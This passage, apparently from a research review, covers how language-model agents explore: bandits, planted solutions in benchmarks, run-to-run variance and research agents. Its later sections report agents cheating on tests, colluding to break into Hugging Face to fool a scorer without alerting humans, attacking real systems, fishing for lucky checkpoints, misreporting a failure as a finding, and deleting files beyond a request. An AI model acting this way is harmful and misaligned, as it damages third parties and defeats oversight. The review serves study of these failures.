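The count leaves out exploring by searching again with different words, but the agents rarely did this either. Multiplying the share of actions that were searches by the average session length gives about one search per session for every agent and for the human demonstrations. A typical session consisted of searching once, opening one product, perhaps choosing a color or size, and buying it.

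A demonstration that goes directly to the right product leaves out the browsing someone might need to find it. Guan and colleagues call this problem hindsight bias. A model that imitates these demonstrations learns what to do when the right product is already in view, but not how to look for it.

To supply the missing behavior, the researchers had GPT-4o explore the store and record what it tried, including dead ends. They kept the runs that succeeded without unnecessary steps and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on them. In a second stage, they compared the model's proposed action with GPT-4o's at the same point, estimated how well each would turn out by continuing the task to the end several times, and trained the model to prefer the better one.

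| Training of the Llama model | Average reward | Best of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Exploratory demonstrations | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Human demonstrations, then second stage | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Exploratory demonstrations, then second stage | 0.72 | 0.84 |

Exploratory demonstrations alone had almost no effect on the average reward, but they greatly improved the best of five attempts. The model had learned to reach better products without learning when searching was worthwhile. The second stage seems to have taught the model this, and the stage worked better after exploratory demonstrations. But the second stage also used GPT-4o's actions, so the table doesn't fully separate the effect of demonstrations from that of reward.

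Guan and colleagues report that exploration helped most on hard tasks, where it raised the average reward from 0.23 to 0.45, and hurt on easy ones, where the average reward fell from 1.00 to 0.89. They classified tasks as easy or hard by the comparison agent's score, which exaggerates both effects. Any other agent would tend to do worse on tasks where the comparison agent got a perfect score, and better on tasks where it did badly. Across all tasks in this comparison, the average reward rose only from 0.70 to 0.72.

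How a model learns from demonstrations can also matter, even if the demonstrations stay the same. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, trained two versions of Qwen3-8B on the same 50,000 records of agents using a computer's command line. The first version learned to predict only the agent's commands, as is usual. The second also learned to predict the computer's responses. Both then received the same reinforcement learning.

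This training raised the standard version's success on single attempts from 9.2 to 12.3 percent, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell slightly, from 24.7 to 23.6 percent. For the version that had learned to predict the output, that share rose from 22.5 to 27.0 percent, though its single-attempt success was lower than the standard version's, at 11.0 percent. Raising the standard version's temperature to match the other's variability didn't close the gap, so added randomness alone doesn't explain the benefit.

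The difference after 16 attempts is 24 tasks solved instead of 21, so it could partly be due to chance. It also measures variety between attempts, which isn't the same as trying something to learn from it. An agent could vary its commands a great deal without using the results of one to choose the next.

### Copying an optimal algorithm

Researchers can generate demonstrations of good exploration in bandits by running an algorithm such as UCB. *EVOLvE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model that is now old, on UCB's choices. A model's win rate was the share of comparisons with other models and set-ups in which it earned significantly more. On ordinary bandits, Flash had a win rate of 27.7 percent when given a plain list of past rounds, and training raised this to 65.6 percent. The larger Gemini 1.5 Pro reached at most 60.0 percent without examples or training, and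 UCB itself reached 90.6 percent.

The training transferred to harder problems. A version trained on easy five-armed bandits had a win rate of 48.4 percent on hard 20-armed ones, compared with 34.0 percent for the untrained model given a summary of past results.

In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied what models learn from this kind of training. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 50-round games with five arms and tested them on 300-round games. One version imitated written UCB calculations. Another received a reward whenever it chose the same arm as UCB, and a third learned from the payoffs alone.

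| Player, 300 rounds | Average reward | Rounds on the best arm | Games without the best arm after round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 63% | 0% |
| Imitated UCB calculations | 1.05 | 81% | 6% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 9% |
| Rewarded with payoffs | 1.01 | 80% | 5% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 5% |
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 72% | 25% |

All three versions earned much more than the untrained model, even in games six times as long as those in training. But they sometimes abandoned the best arm, which the untrained model never did. Each player played only 64 games, so the 9 percent for the version rewarded for matching UCB is six games, compared with three for UCB. That difference could easily be due to chance.

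The model's written reasoning is better evidence of a greedy bias. In 98 percent of its explanations, the version rewarded for matching UCB used a changed formula:

$$\text{UCB: } \hat\mu_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_a}} \qquad\quad \text{learned: } \hat\mu_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\log (N_a+1)}{N_a}}$$

As before, $\hat\mu_a$ is the arm's average and $N_a$ its number of pulls, and $C$ is 0.5. The learned formula leaves out the round number $t$, so an arm's bonus stays the same until the model pulls that arm again. In UCB, a neglected arm's bonus grows with $t$, which eventually brings the algorithm back to it.

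Suppose a good arm gives 0 points on its first pull and another arm averages 0.6. Under the learned formula, the good arm's score stays at 0.42, below the other arm's average, so the model returns to it only if that average falls. Under UCB, the good arm's score overtakes the other arm's after about 15 rounds.

Chen and colleagues explain how copying UCB can produce this. As UCB gathers evidence, it chooses the arm with the highest average more and more often. It did so in 83 percent of the first 50 rounds, the length of a training game. A model that always picks that arm can therefore match UCB most of the time, and the rare rounds in which UCB explores have little influence on training.

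Imitating the full calculation kept the model closer to UCB, but its calculation errors jumped at round 51, just past the length of the training games. A version trained on rewards of 0 and 1 made systematic mistakes when rewards were negative. Transfer to longer games and new payoffs is therefore possible, but it depends on what the training examples covered.

### Weighing the explanations

Training rewards and demonstrations are the best-supported causes, because researchers changed them directly and exploration changed as a result. But they can't explain all the results. Qwen3-4B discovered only 28.5 percent of the checkpoints even before it was trained on tasks, and Gemma was greedy on bandits before Schmied and colleagues trained it.

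Another possible cause is that agents make poor use of the record of their past results. In an experiment by Nie and colleagues, summaries of past results raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's win rate from 45.5 to 60.0 percent but lowered that of the small Gemma 9B from 10.5 to 5.3 percent. In WebShop, telling GPT-4o to explore raised its average reward only from 0.58 to 0.59, while organizing its history as a tree of attempts with notes raised it to 0.71. The tree prompt also encouraged the model to backtrack and return to earlier finds, so the gain can't be attributed to the format of the record alone.

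In a cleaner test, Schmied and colleagues made the model try every arm once at the start, which supplied the missing evidence without changing how the model read it. Gemma 27B then did almost as well as UCB. On these bandits, it could use the results once it had them, so its main problem was that it didn't collect them. This fits their earlier finding that Gemma could usually work out which arm UCB would choose but often chose another. Training on UCB's choices brought the 2-billion-parameter model's regret close to UCB's, with or without written reasoning.

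Prior beliefs about the options probably matter more in familiar settings. The effect of misleading arm names is direct evidence of this. Ye and colleagues found a similar problem when they altered households by moving objects, changing what the agent had to do before using them, or adding similar-looking ones. The agent trained only on tasks did much worse there, while performance fell the least for the agent that had mixed training and explored first. But beliefs about particular options can't explain why Gemma stopped trying buttons named after colors, since the names gave no reason to prefer one button.

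*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) attributes poor exploration to a more general prior, a tendency to pursue whatever reward is already available. Its agents settled on exploitative strategies while training in small grid worlds. A prompt to consider unexplored areas increased exploration at first, but didn't solve the problem. A longer history, a change in how training assigned credit to individual actions, and a bonus for more varied output also failed to solve it, and a large bonus made the model incoherent. The researchers didn't change the supposed prior itself, so it remains a guess based on the failure of these other fixes.

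## What realistic agent benchmarks show

In a simulated protein search, the experimenter knows which candidate is best. With a real software bug, the experimenter usually doesn't know what else the agent could have tried, and the final score measures only whether the fix worked. Evidence about exploration therefore has to come from the transcript, the record of everything the agent wrote, ran and saw. Transcripts are hard to interpret because an agent that opens forty files may be searching carefully or lost. One solution is to plant a good option in the environment and check whether the agent takes it.

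### Answers left in plain sight

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench contains varied command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Verified contains real bug reports and requests from software projects, and AppWorld contains everyday errands in simulated apps such as email and calendars. In the first two, they put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, they added a command to the help page with the description "returns the complete solution to this task".

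They counted a solution as found if it appeared in the output of one of the agent's commands, and as used if any of the agent's commands referred to it. Each agent attempted each task ten times. The table shows both as percentages of all runs.

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-120b: found | used | GLM-4.7: found | used | Command A: found | used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81 | 37 | 79 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
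| SWE-Bench Verified | 98 | 17 | 53 | 6 | 94 | 15 |
| AppWorld | 98 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.3 | 91 | 6 |

Command A is a model from the company Cohere, and the version tested had extra training on command-line tasks. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 46 percent of the runs that found it, and the other two models did so in about 63 percent. The paper's claim that agents ignore most of the solutions they discover is therefore too strong for two of the three models on Terminal-Bench, but it holds for all three on the other benchmarks.

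The label "used" is also generous, because a run counts even if the model only displays the file. Planting solutions raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate from 44.5 to 55.9 percent on Terminal-Bench, but only from 45.9 to 46.9 percent on SWE-Bench. If the model had followed the solution in a random 17 percent of its SWE-Bench runs, the gain should have been about nine points. The model must have often displayed the solution without following it, or displayed it mainly on tasks it would have solved anyway.

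Engländer and colleagues call the missing behavior environmental curiosity, the ability to recognize and investigate observations that are relevant but unexpected. Exploring by opening an unfamiliar file takes only one command out of dozens, so the effort can't explain why agents so rarely do it. The experiment didn't include any of the leading closed models, which may do better.

### What changes how often agents look

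According to the paper's abstract, the tools in the scaffold, the amount of reasoning and the training data all influence curiosity. The researchers also found that the prompt affects it.

The researchers compared agents that had only a command line with agents that also had a dedicated file editor. On SWE-Bench, the editor reduced gpt-oss-120b's use of the solution from 17 to 11 percent of runs in one scaffold and from 16 to 8 percent in another. A version of Command A trained on similar bug-fixing tasks also used the solution less with the editor. They suspect that an agent with an editor goes straight to a learned editing routine, while an agent without one has to look around first.

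The editor also raised the success rate in every setup, which is an exception to Engländer and colleagues' claim that optimizing for curiosity consistently improves performance. A developer who chose between these scaffolds by benchmark score would pick the one in which the agent looks around less.

More reasoning had a larger effect. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used 18 percent of the solutions it found at low reasoning effort, 37 percent at medium and 46 percent at high. On AppWorld, it almost never used them at any effort level. Changing the temperature from 0 to 1 made no difference on Terminal-Bench and little difference in most of the bandit experiments.

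The wording of the prompt mattered too:

| Prompt for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench | Runs that used the solution | Success without planted solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 40.0% |
| Explore first | 29% | 41.4% |
| Explore first and be curious | 30% | 42.4% |
| Explore first and reflect at each step | 31% | 42.9% |
| Explore first and investigate every file | 37% | 44.5% |

The 37 percent in the first table therefore already includes the benefit of the most exploratory prompt. That prompt also produced the highest success rate on the ordinary benchmark, although the one-point differences between neighboring rows could be due to chance.

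The researchers tested the effect of training data by training one version of Command A on varied command-line tasks and another only on AppWorld tasks. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained version used the planted solution in 3.7 percent of runs, and the broadly trained version in 6.3 percent. Without planted solutions, the narrowly trained version succeeded more often on a single attempt (43.8 against 34.7 percent) but solved slightly fewer tasks at least once in ten attempts (62.0 against 64.3 percent). The researchers conclude that narrow training reduces the variety of solutions an agent tries. The difference after ten attempts is weak evidence for this, because each figure averages three training runs and the two versions' results overlapped.

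They also tried to train curiosity directly. One method selected training examples with curious first steps, another removed files partway through a task and later put them back, and a third inserted bad steps from which the model had to recover. None increased the use of solutions. All three trained the model to imitate examples, whereas the mixed training of Ye and colleagues, which did improve exploration, rewarded the agent for what it discovered.

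### Whether the agents were being honest

An agent that ignores an answer key may be behaving well. It might infer that the user wants it to do the work itself, or that running an unknown script is unsafe. In a test for cheating, opening the file would count against the model. If agents left the solutions alone for these reasons, their low rates of using them would be weak evidence about how they explore.

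Engländer and colleagues checked the agents' written reasoning for signs of this. They took the runs in which an agent found the solution but didn't use it, and had GLM-4.7 classify what the agent wrote in the three turns after each time it saw the solution.

| Model and benchmark | Never mentioned it | Mentioned it, no plan to use it | Suspected a trap | Preferred its own approach | Planned to use it but didn't |
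|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Terminal-Bench | 50.0% | 44.6% | 0% | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-Bench | 96.8% | 0.8% | 0% | 2.4% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, AppWorld | 78.3% | 21.0% | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |
| GLM-4.7, Terminal-Bench | 75.7% | 19.5% | 0% | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| GLM-4.7, SWE-Bench | 98.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.9% | 0% |
| GLM-4.7, AppWorld | 99.6% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |

Explicit refusals were rare, but a model doesn't always write down its reasons. Training against cheating could teach it to pass over such files without comment, and the transcript would look the same as if it had missed their relevance. The second column is especially ambiguous, because an agent that mentions the solution and moves on may have missed its relevance or thought it off limits.

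The file names provide better evidence on whether honesty holds the agents back. An agent that avoids answer keys on principle has no reason to avoid a README, where programmers usually explain a project. When the researchers put the solution in README.md, gpt-oss-120b used it in 37.5 percent of runs, compared with 37.1 percent for solution.sh. In a separate test on SWE-Bench, the rate was 8.4 percent for a file called SOLUTION.sh and 7.0 percent for one whose name identified it as the solution to this specific task, to be read first. If honesty were the obstacle, the README name should have raised the rate, and the more explicit name should have lowered it much more than it did.

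The researchers also asked gpt-oss-120b, when it first saw the file, to consider whether anything it had observed could be relevant to the task. The share of runs that used the solution rose from 37 to 53 percent. This supports inattention as an explanation, since the message didn't mention the file or give permission to use it, although a model might take such a hint as permission. When the researchers told the agent in its prompt to find and run the file, the share rose to 95 percent. This shows that the agent could use the solution, but not that it had been inattentive, since an agent waiting for permission would have done the same.

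Inattention is therefore the likelier explanation on Terminal-Bench. The case for it is weaker on AppWorld, where the gap is largest and the researchers didn't try other names or hints. In one run, the task was to message roommates and friends who had no account with a payment app. The agent listed the available apps, which included "solution" alongside Amazon, Gmail and Spotify, and went straight to the phone app. It may have missed what the command offered, or it may have considered the phone app the obvious way to do the task.

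### Ten runs of the same agent

Transcripts can also show how much an agent's approach varies when it repeats a task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs of three open models on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified. Each model attempted every task ten times in each setup, which combined one of two scaffolds with one of two temperatures. Scores from single passes through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points within a setup, so a two-point improvement in one pass may be luck.

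Pairs of runs usually diverged within the first 1 percent of their text. For DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, the median first difference was at the fifth token at its usual temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero. Runs can differ even at temperature zero because of rounding and the way servers process requests in groups.

In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero had to change how part of the Django web framework worked. Their first 93 tokens were identical, but then one wrote "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded.

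The measurement records the first difference in wording between runs, and most such differences are harmless, so it can't show that agents commit to a strategy in their first few words. Two runs that agreed on each token 90 percent of the time would typically diverge by about the seventh token, even if they went on to do the same thing. In the Django example, a small difference in wording came before a large difference in the search, but the example doesn't establish how often this happens or whether the wording caused the different search.

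Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting three numbers that show how much success varies between runs:

- pass@1 is the chance that a single run succeeds.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds.
- pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed.

Suppose that an agent solves a task in 60 percent of runs and that the runs are independent. With k = 5:

$$\text{pass@}1 = 0.6$$

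$$\text{pass@}5 = 1 - 0.4^5 = 0.990$$

$$\text{pass}^\wedge 5 = 0.6^5 = 0.078$$

Someone who can make five attempts and keep the best will almost certainly get a solution, but the agent will succeed five times in a row only 8 percent of the time.

In practice, testers don't know the true success rate and have to estimate these numbers from $m$ recorded runs, of which $c$ succeeded:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \qquad\quad \text{pass}^\wedge k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

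Here $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $m$. If six of ten runs succeeded, the estimate of pass@5 is 1, because only four runs failed and so any five include a success. The estimate of pass^5 is 6/252, or 0.024. Both differ from the true values above because ten runs are a small sample. The formulas are correct on average over many such samples.

A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks, so very different agents can get the same score. One agent might have a 60 percent chance of solving each task on any attempt, and another might always solve the same 60 percent of tasks and never the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 60 percent, but the first has a pass@5 of 99 percent and a pass^5 of 8 percent, while the second scores 60 percent on both.

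Real agents fall between these extremes. The table compares two real agents with imaginary agents that have the same pass@1 but are equally likely to solve every task.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Same pass@1, all tasks equally hard | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| Devstral 2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| Same pass@1, all tasks equally hard | 63.5% | 99.4% | 10.3% |

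Over five runs, DeepSWE-preview gets the same result every time on 63 percent of tasks, and Devstral 2 does so on 73 percent. Repeating the run helps on the other tasks.

The researchers call this variation "stochastic exploration". It is exploration only in a loose sense, because the fifth run can't use anything the first four discovered. It resembles splitting a search budget into separate runs, which helped models that followed their first path to the end. It also requires a way to identify the successful run. SWE-Bench has automated tests for this, but open-ended work often has nothing comparable.

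### Six days for a research question

Research is a harder test of exploration because part of the job is deciding which approaches are worth trying. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and controlled. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it started with.

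An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 for calls to the model and a separate computing budget. It could use the web and delegate work to subagents. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the personas paper a 2 and the tables paper a 1.

In pilot runs, the agents settled on an approach too quickly, so the researchers added a gate that stopped the agent from starting the paper during the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that the agent had explored enough. This didn't solve the problem. The personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods, but it stopped exploring after five hours, when it saw some positive results from the first method and dropped the other two. The tables agent continued into the second day but still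 committed to its main finding 40 hours earlier than planned.

The hours an agent spends can be misleading, since it may do in five hours what takes a person several days. The stronger evidence is that the personas agent had listed three methods and tested only one. It seems to have stopped searching because of an early partial success, much as Qwen and OLMo stopped trying new arms once they got a positive number of points.

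Early failures had a similar effect. Both agents started with their most ambitious ideas, rejected them after tests on small datasets that could easily have missed a real effect, and gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. An agent following the greedy rule can likewise abandon the best arm of a bandit after one unlucky pull.

The agents stopped after using less than half of their budget for model calls, although they could see how much remained and had been told to use it. A subagent that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of review, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than changing course.

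This study is small, with two main runs, two pilots and one repetition using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The repetition reproduced nearly all of the failures. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The study also didn't directly test whether more exploration would have helped. The tables agent explored for longer than the personas agent and got the lower grade, but the two had different questions and graders, so the comparison is weak evidence.

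### More experiments without more ideas

A larger experiment shows why the amount of work an agent does is a poor measure of its exploration. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a better method for post-training a language model. Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time. Epoch compared their methods with one from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen.

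Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after Epoch accounted for how much it slowed training. When progress stalled, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs. Because results vary by chance, the best of many reruns makes a method look better than it is. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

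In the noisy protein search, the agents kept lucky readings instead of using repeated measurements to expose them. Many of the runs tested nothing new, so counting experiments would have overstated how much the agents explored.

Epoch also tested Fable 5.1, a newer model that had probably seen the human paper in training. It began to implement the paper's method but gave up after several experiments had negative results. Experimenters usually don't know whether an option an agent abandons was a good one, but in this case they knew it was. The agent may have implemented the method incorrectly, in which case the negative results were weak evidence against the method.

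Epoch found similar problems when it tested six models on 11 tasks based on its staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Repeating a few of the failed runs with a higher limit would have exposed the mistake.

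A second round used newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a task that involved making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one in a single try. Stopping after the first attempt does little harm on a task like that, but it does the most harm on the remaining tasks, where first attempts tend to fall short.

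### Equal scores, different searches

An ordinary success rate may not show these differences. On the unmodified Terminal-Bench, Engländer and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 44.6 percent for GLM-4.7 and 44.5 percent for gpt-oss-120b. When the working folder contained solutions, GLM-4.7 used them in 50 percent of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 37 percent, and their success rates rose to 62.0 and 55.9 percent.

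The same can happen with two versions of one model. With planted solutions, the version of Command A trained on command-line tasks succeeded in 45.1 percent of Terminal-Bench runs, and the version trained on AppWorld tasks succeeded in 44.6 percent. But the first version used the planted solution in 50 percent of runs and the second in 41 percent, partly because the second found it less often (in about 65 percent of runs, against 80 percent).

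Using pass@k as well would not have identified the more curious model. On the unmodified benchmark, gpt-oss-120b solved 67.5 percent of tasks at least once in ten attempts, and GLM-4.7 solved 62.5 percent. The gap could be due to chance, but it favors gpt-oss-120b, which more often ignored a solution it could see. Variety between runs is separate from attention within a run, and testing attention requires putting something unexpected in the agent's environment.

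## Incidents and the risks of too much or too little exploration

An agent that seldom looks beyond the obvious approach, like those that ignored planted solutions, has few chances to cause trouble elsewhere, but it can still do damage by acting on an assumption it never tested. An agent that looks further may find a better method, or it may find a system it should not touch. Incidents from the summer of 2026 include harm from both too little exploration and too much.

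### A search that left the test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to one another. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a safety research group.

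Each agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be exploited that way. Wijk and colleagues explain that these programs were included by accident, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a weakness can be exploited. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each one to work alone. Some of them, usually ones with impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for other agents on a shared server. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

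The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed that the scoring software would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to fool it and hoped to find information about it on Hugging Face. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI never implemented this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

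Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the motives, sometimes more than one per agent, of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as seeking access to the scorer or information about it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other runs, and 44 as engaged in "opportunistic exploration". The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail, and the labeling model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two models involved in the attack.

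Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Between three and six considered alerting a human, and none did. Some noted that they had no obvious way to report the problem, but they didn't look for one, even though they had spent days looking for ways around the scorer.

### Exploring for the group

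Some of these agents explored in the strict sense of giving up expected reward for information. They ran experiments that could ruin their own runs so they could tell the other agents what happened. Some agents designed their experiments to send back information about the scorer after the agents had submitted their answers and shut down.

In the horizon task, people have no reason to explore with their last choice. The message board gave agents a reason to, because an agent's last action could inform hundreds of others that still had time left. Agents coordinating the work recruited volunteers that were near the end of their budgets and pressed agents that believed they had already spoiled their chance of passing. This is a sensible way for a group to explore, since these agents had the least to lose. One agent estimated that its planned experiment carried a risk of more than 10 percent to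 its own task and was unlikely to add much, so it cancelled it.

Much of the attack on Hugging Face was less calculated. Agents often had no clear plan for how it would help them and were just looking for something interesting.

The bandit experiments would have been little help in predicting this. They mostly show models settling early on one of a few listed options, whereas these agents searched for days for options that nobody had listed. Every arm of a bandit is allowed, so a bandit can't measure whether an agent will take a forbidden option. Most bandit players also have nobody to copy or inform, but on the message board, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active during the main attack quickly joined it.

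One bandit result from Austin and colleagues does fit the incidents: models became more likely to switch arms once payoffs fell below zero. An agent with an impossible task sees only failures, so the same tendency would keep it trying new approaches. However, the experiment used much weaker models and three harmless arms, so the similarity is only suggestive.

The 1,200 agents on the message board were also a small minority, 6 percent of the total if OpenAI launched 20,000. A model could settle early in most runs and still produce hundreds of wide-ranging searches in a batch that large.

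### Assumptions that went untested

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered real companies' systems during security exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. During the run, the model mostly described the internet it had reached as a simulation. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model each output from the run in isolation, and they judged 79 percent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly described the system as real in only 1 percent of its steps, and it never systematically tested whether it was.

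A simple calculation shows why such a test would have been worthwhile. Let $p$ be the probability that the systems are real, $B$ the value of completing the exercise, $H$ the harm of attacking a real system, and $c$ the cost of a reliable check. If the agent stops whenever the check shows that the systems are real, the expected values are

$$\text{continue without checking: } (1-p)B - pH \qquad\quad \text{check first: } (1-p)B - c$$

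Checking is therefore better than continuing whenever $pH > c$. When Anthropic paused a replay and asked for the probability that the target was real, the model answered 5 percent. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 percent. If the harm were 100 times the value of completing the exercise, then even at 1 percent a check would be worth nearly as much as completing the exercise.

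An agent that gives no weight to harm has an $H$ of zero and no reason to check. Its failure to check could reflect the weight it gives to harm instead of how it explores. Anthropic's replays provide some evidence on this. At one point in the run, adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model stated this from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 percent. The model stopped using its original route to upload the package only when a line explicitly stated that the system was live on the public internet. So the model gave harm some weight, but ordinary evidence hardly affected what it did.

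The other incidents involved different mistakes. In one, an internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens investigating whether its surroundings were real after its target machine shut down, and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It had counted 31 percent of the evidence as signs of a real system, while a fresh copy of the model counted 66 percent. The model's main problem was how it interpreted evidence, so gathering more might not have helped.

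Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company, but assumed that the exercise covered the company because the company's name nearly matched the fictional target's. The model needed to test its assumption that it had permission, but it raised the question of permission in only 1.5 percent of replays. In the unedited replays, it acted against the company's system 69 percent of the time. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but adding a notice that prohibited access reduced the figure to 23 percent.

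An agent's own earlier actions can also make it less likely to reconsider. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the exercise's limits into the Mythos 5 run. The model stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40 percent when it came three steps earlier. Agents in bandit and foraging tasks similarly settle into repeating what they have already done.

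### Two risk profiles

These incidents suggest two broad patterns of risk:

| | Too little exploration | Too much exploration |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | Commits early to a plan or to one reading of its situation | Keeps trying new routes after the permitted ones have failed |
| Likely harms | Missed warnings and actions based on untested assumptions | Actions outside the task, contact with systems it doesn't need, and irreversible side effects |
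| Example | Mythos 5 never properly tested whether the internet was real | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for clues about their scorer |

A single run can fit both patterns. Mythos 5 tried one email provider after another, looked for a phone number and tried to get money to pay for one, without testing its basic assumption. The OpenAI agents made an enormous effort to get around a check that didn't exist. The total amount of exploration is therefore a poor guide to risk. It matters more whether the agent is exploring to find another way to reach its goal or to find out whether it should go ahead.

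Too little exploration can also lead to actions that look like too much. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to tidy a folder of five files. Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, deleted all of them, including the only copy of the passwords for a live system. This went beyond the request, but the agent could have avoided it by asking about the files it was unsure of. Opening them is not always safe, because the paper's benchmark also counts reading some sensitive files as overstepping.

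### How often agents overstep in controlled tests

Qu and colleagues tested agents on 500 everyday tasks that they could complete without overstepping. Across combinations of four scaffolds and six models, agents overstepped in 0.2 to 27.7 percent of runs. The highest rate came from Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, but the same model overstepped in only 1.1 percent of runs in OpenHands, a scaffold that asks before continuing. Human reviewers disagreed with about a quarter of the violations flagged in a sample of 50 runs, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

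The wording of the prompt also affected the results. On 76 paired tasks in Claude Code, removing the statement of what the user had authorized raised GLM-4.6's rate from 0 to 17.1 percent. In the larger and more varied set, the effect was only 2.6 points. A test that spells out the limits may therefore make an agent look more careful than it will be when users don't state them.

Agents generally cheat more often when they can't succeed within the rules. Impossible tasks are useful for testing because, as *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out, any reported success must come from a shortcut. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), GPT-5 cheated on 54 percent of one set of impossible coding tasks. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

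*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 30 security tasks whose goals lay outside the permitted area. The models broke the limits in an estimated 13 to 66 percent of runs. In 4 to 32 percent, the violation was certain, because the agent handed in a secret it could only have obtained by breaking the limits. Caldwell and colleagues consider their estimates an upper bound on how often models would break the limits if a permitted route to the goal existed.

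One of their tasks shows that finding a forbidden option is different from using it. The agent has to check whether an ordinary user can read a restricted help-desk ticket. With no restrictions, one agent found a function that let it reassign the ticket to itself, and used it to read the ticket. With a rule against changing ownership, some agents found the same function and stopped without using it. More capable agents also don't necessarily break more rules. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 10 percentage points more of the unrestricted tasks than Sonnet 4.6, and stayed within the limits 35.6 points more often.

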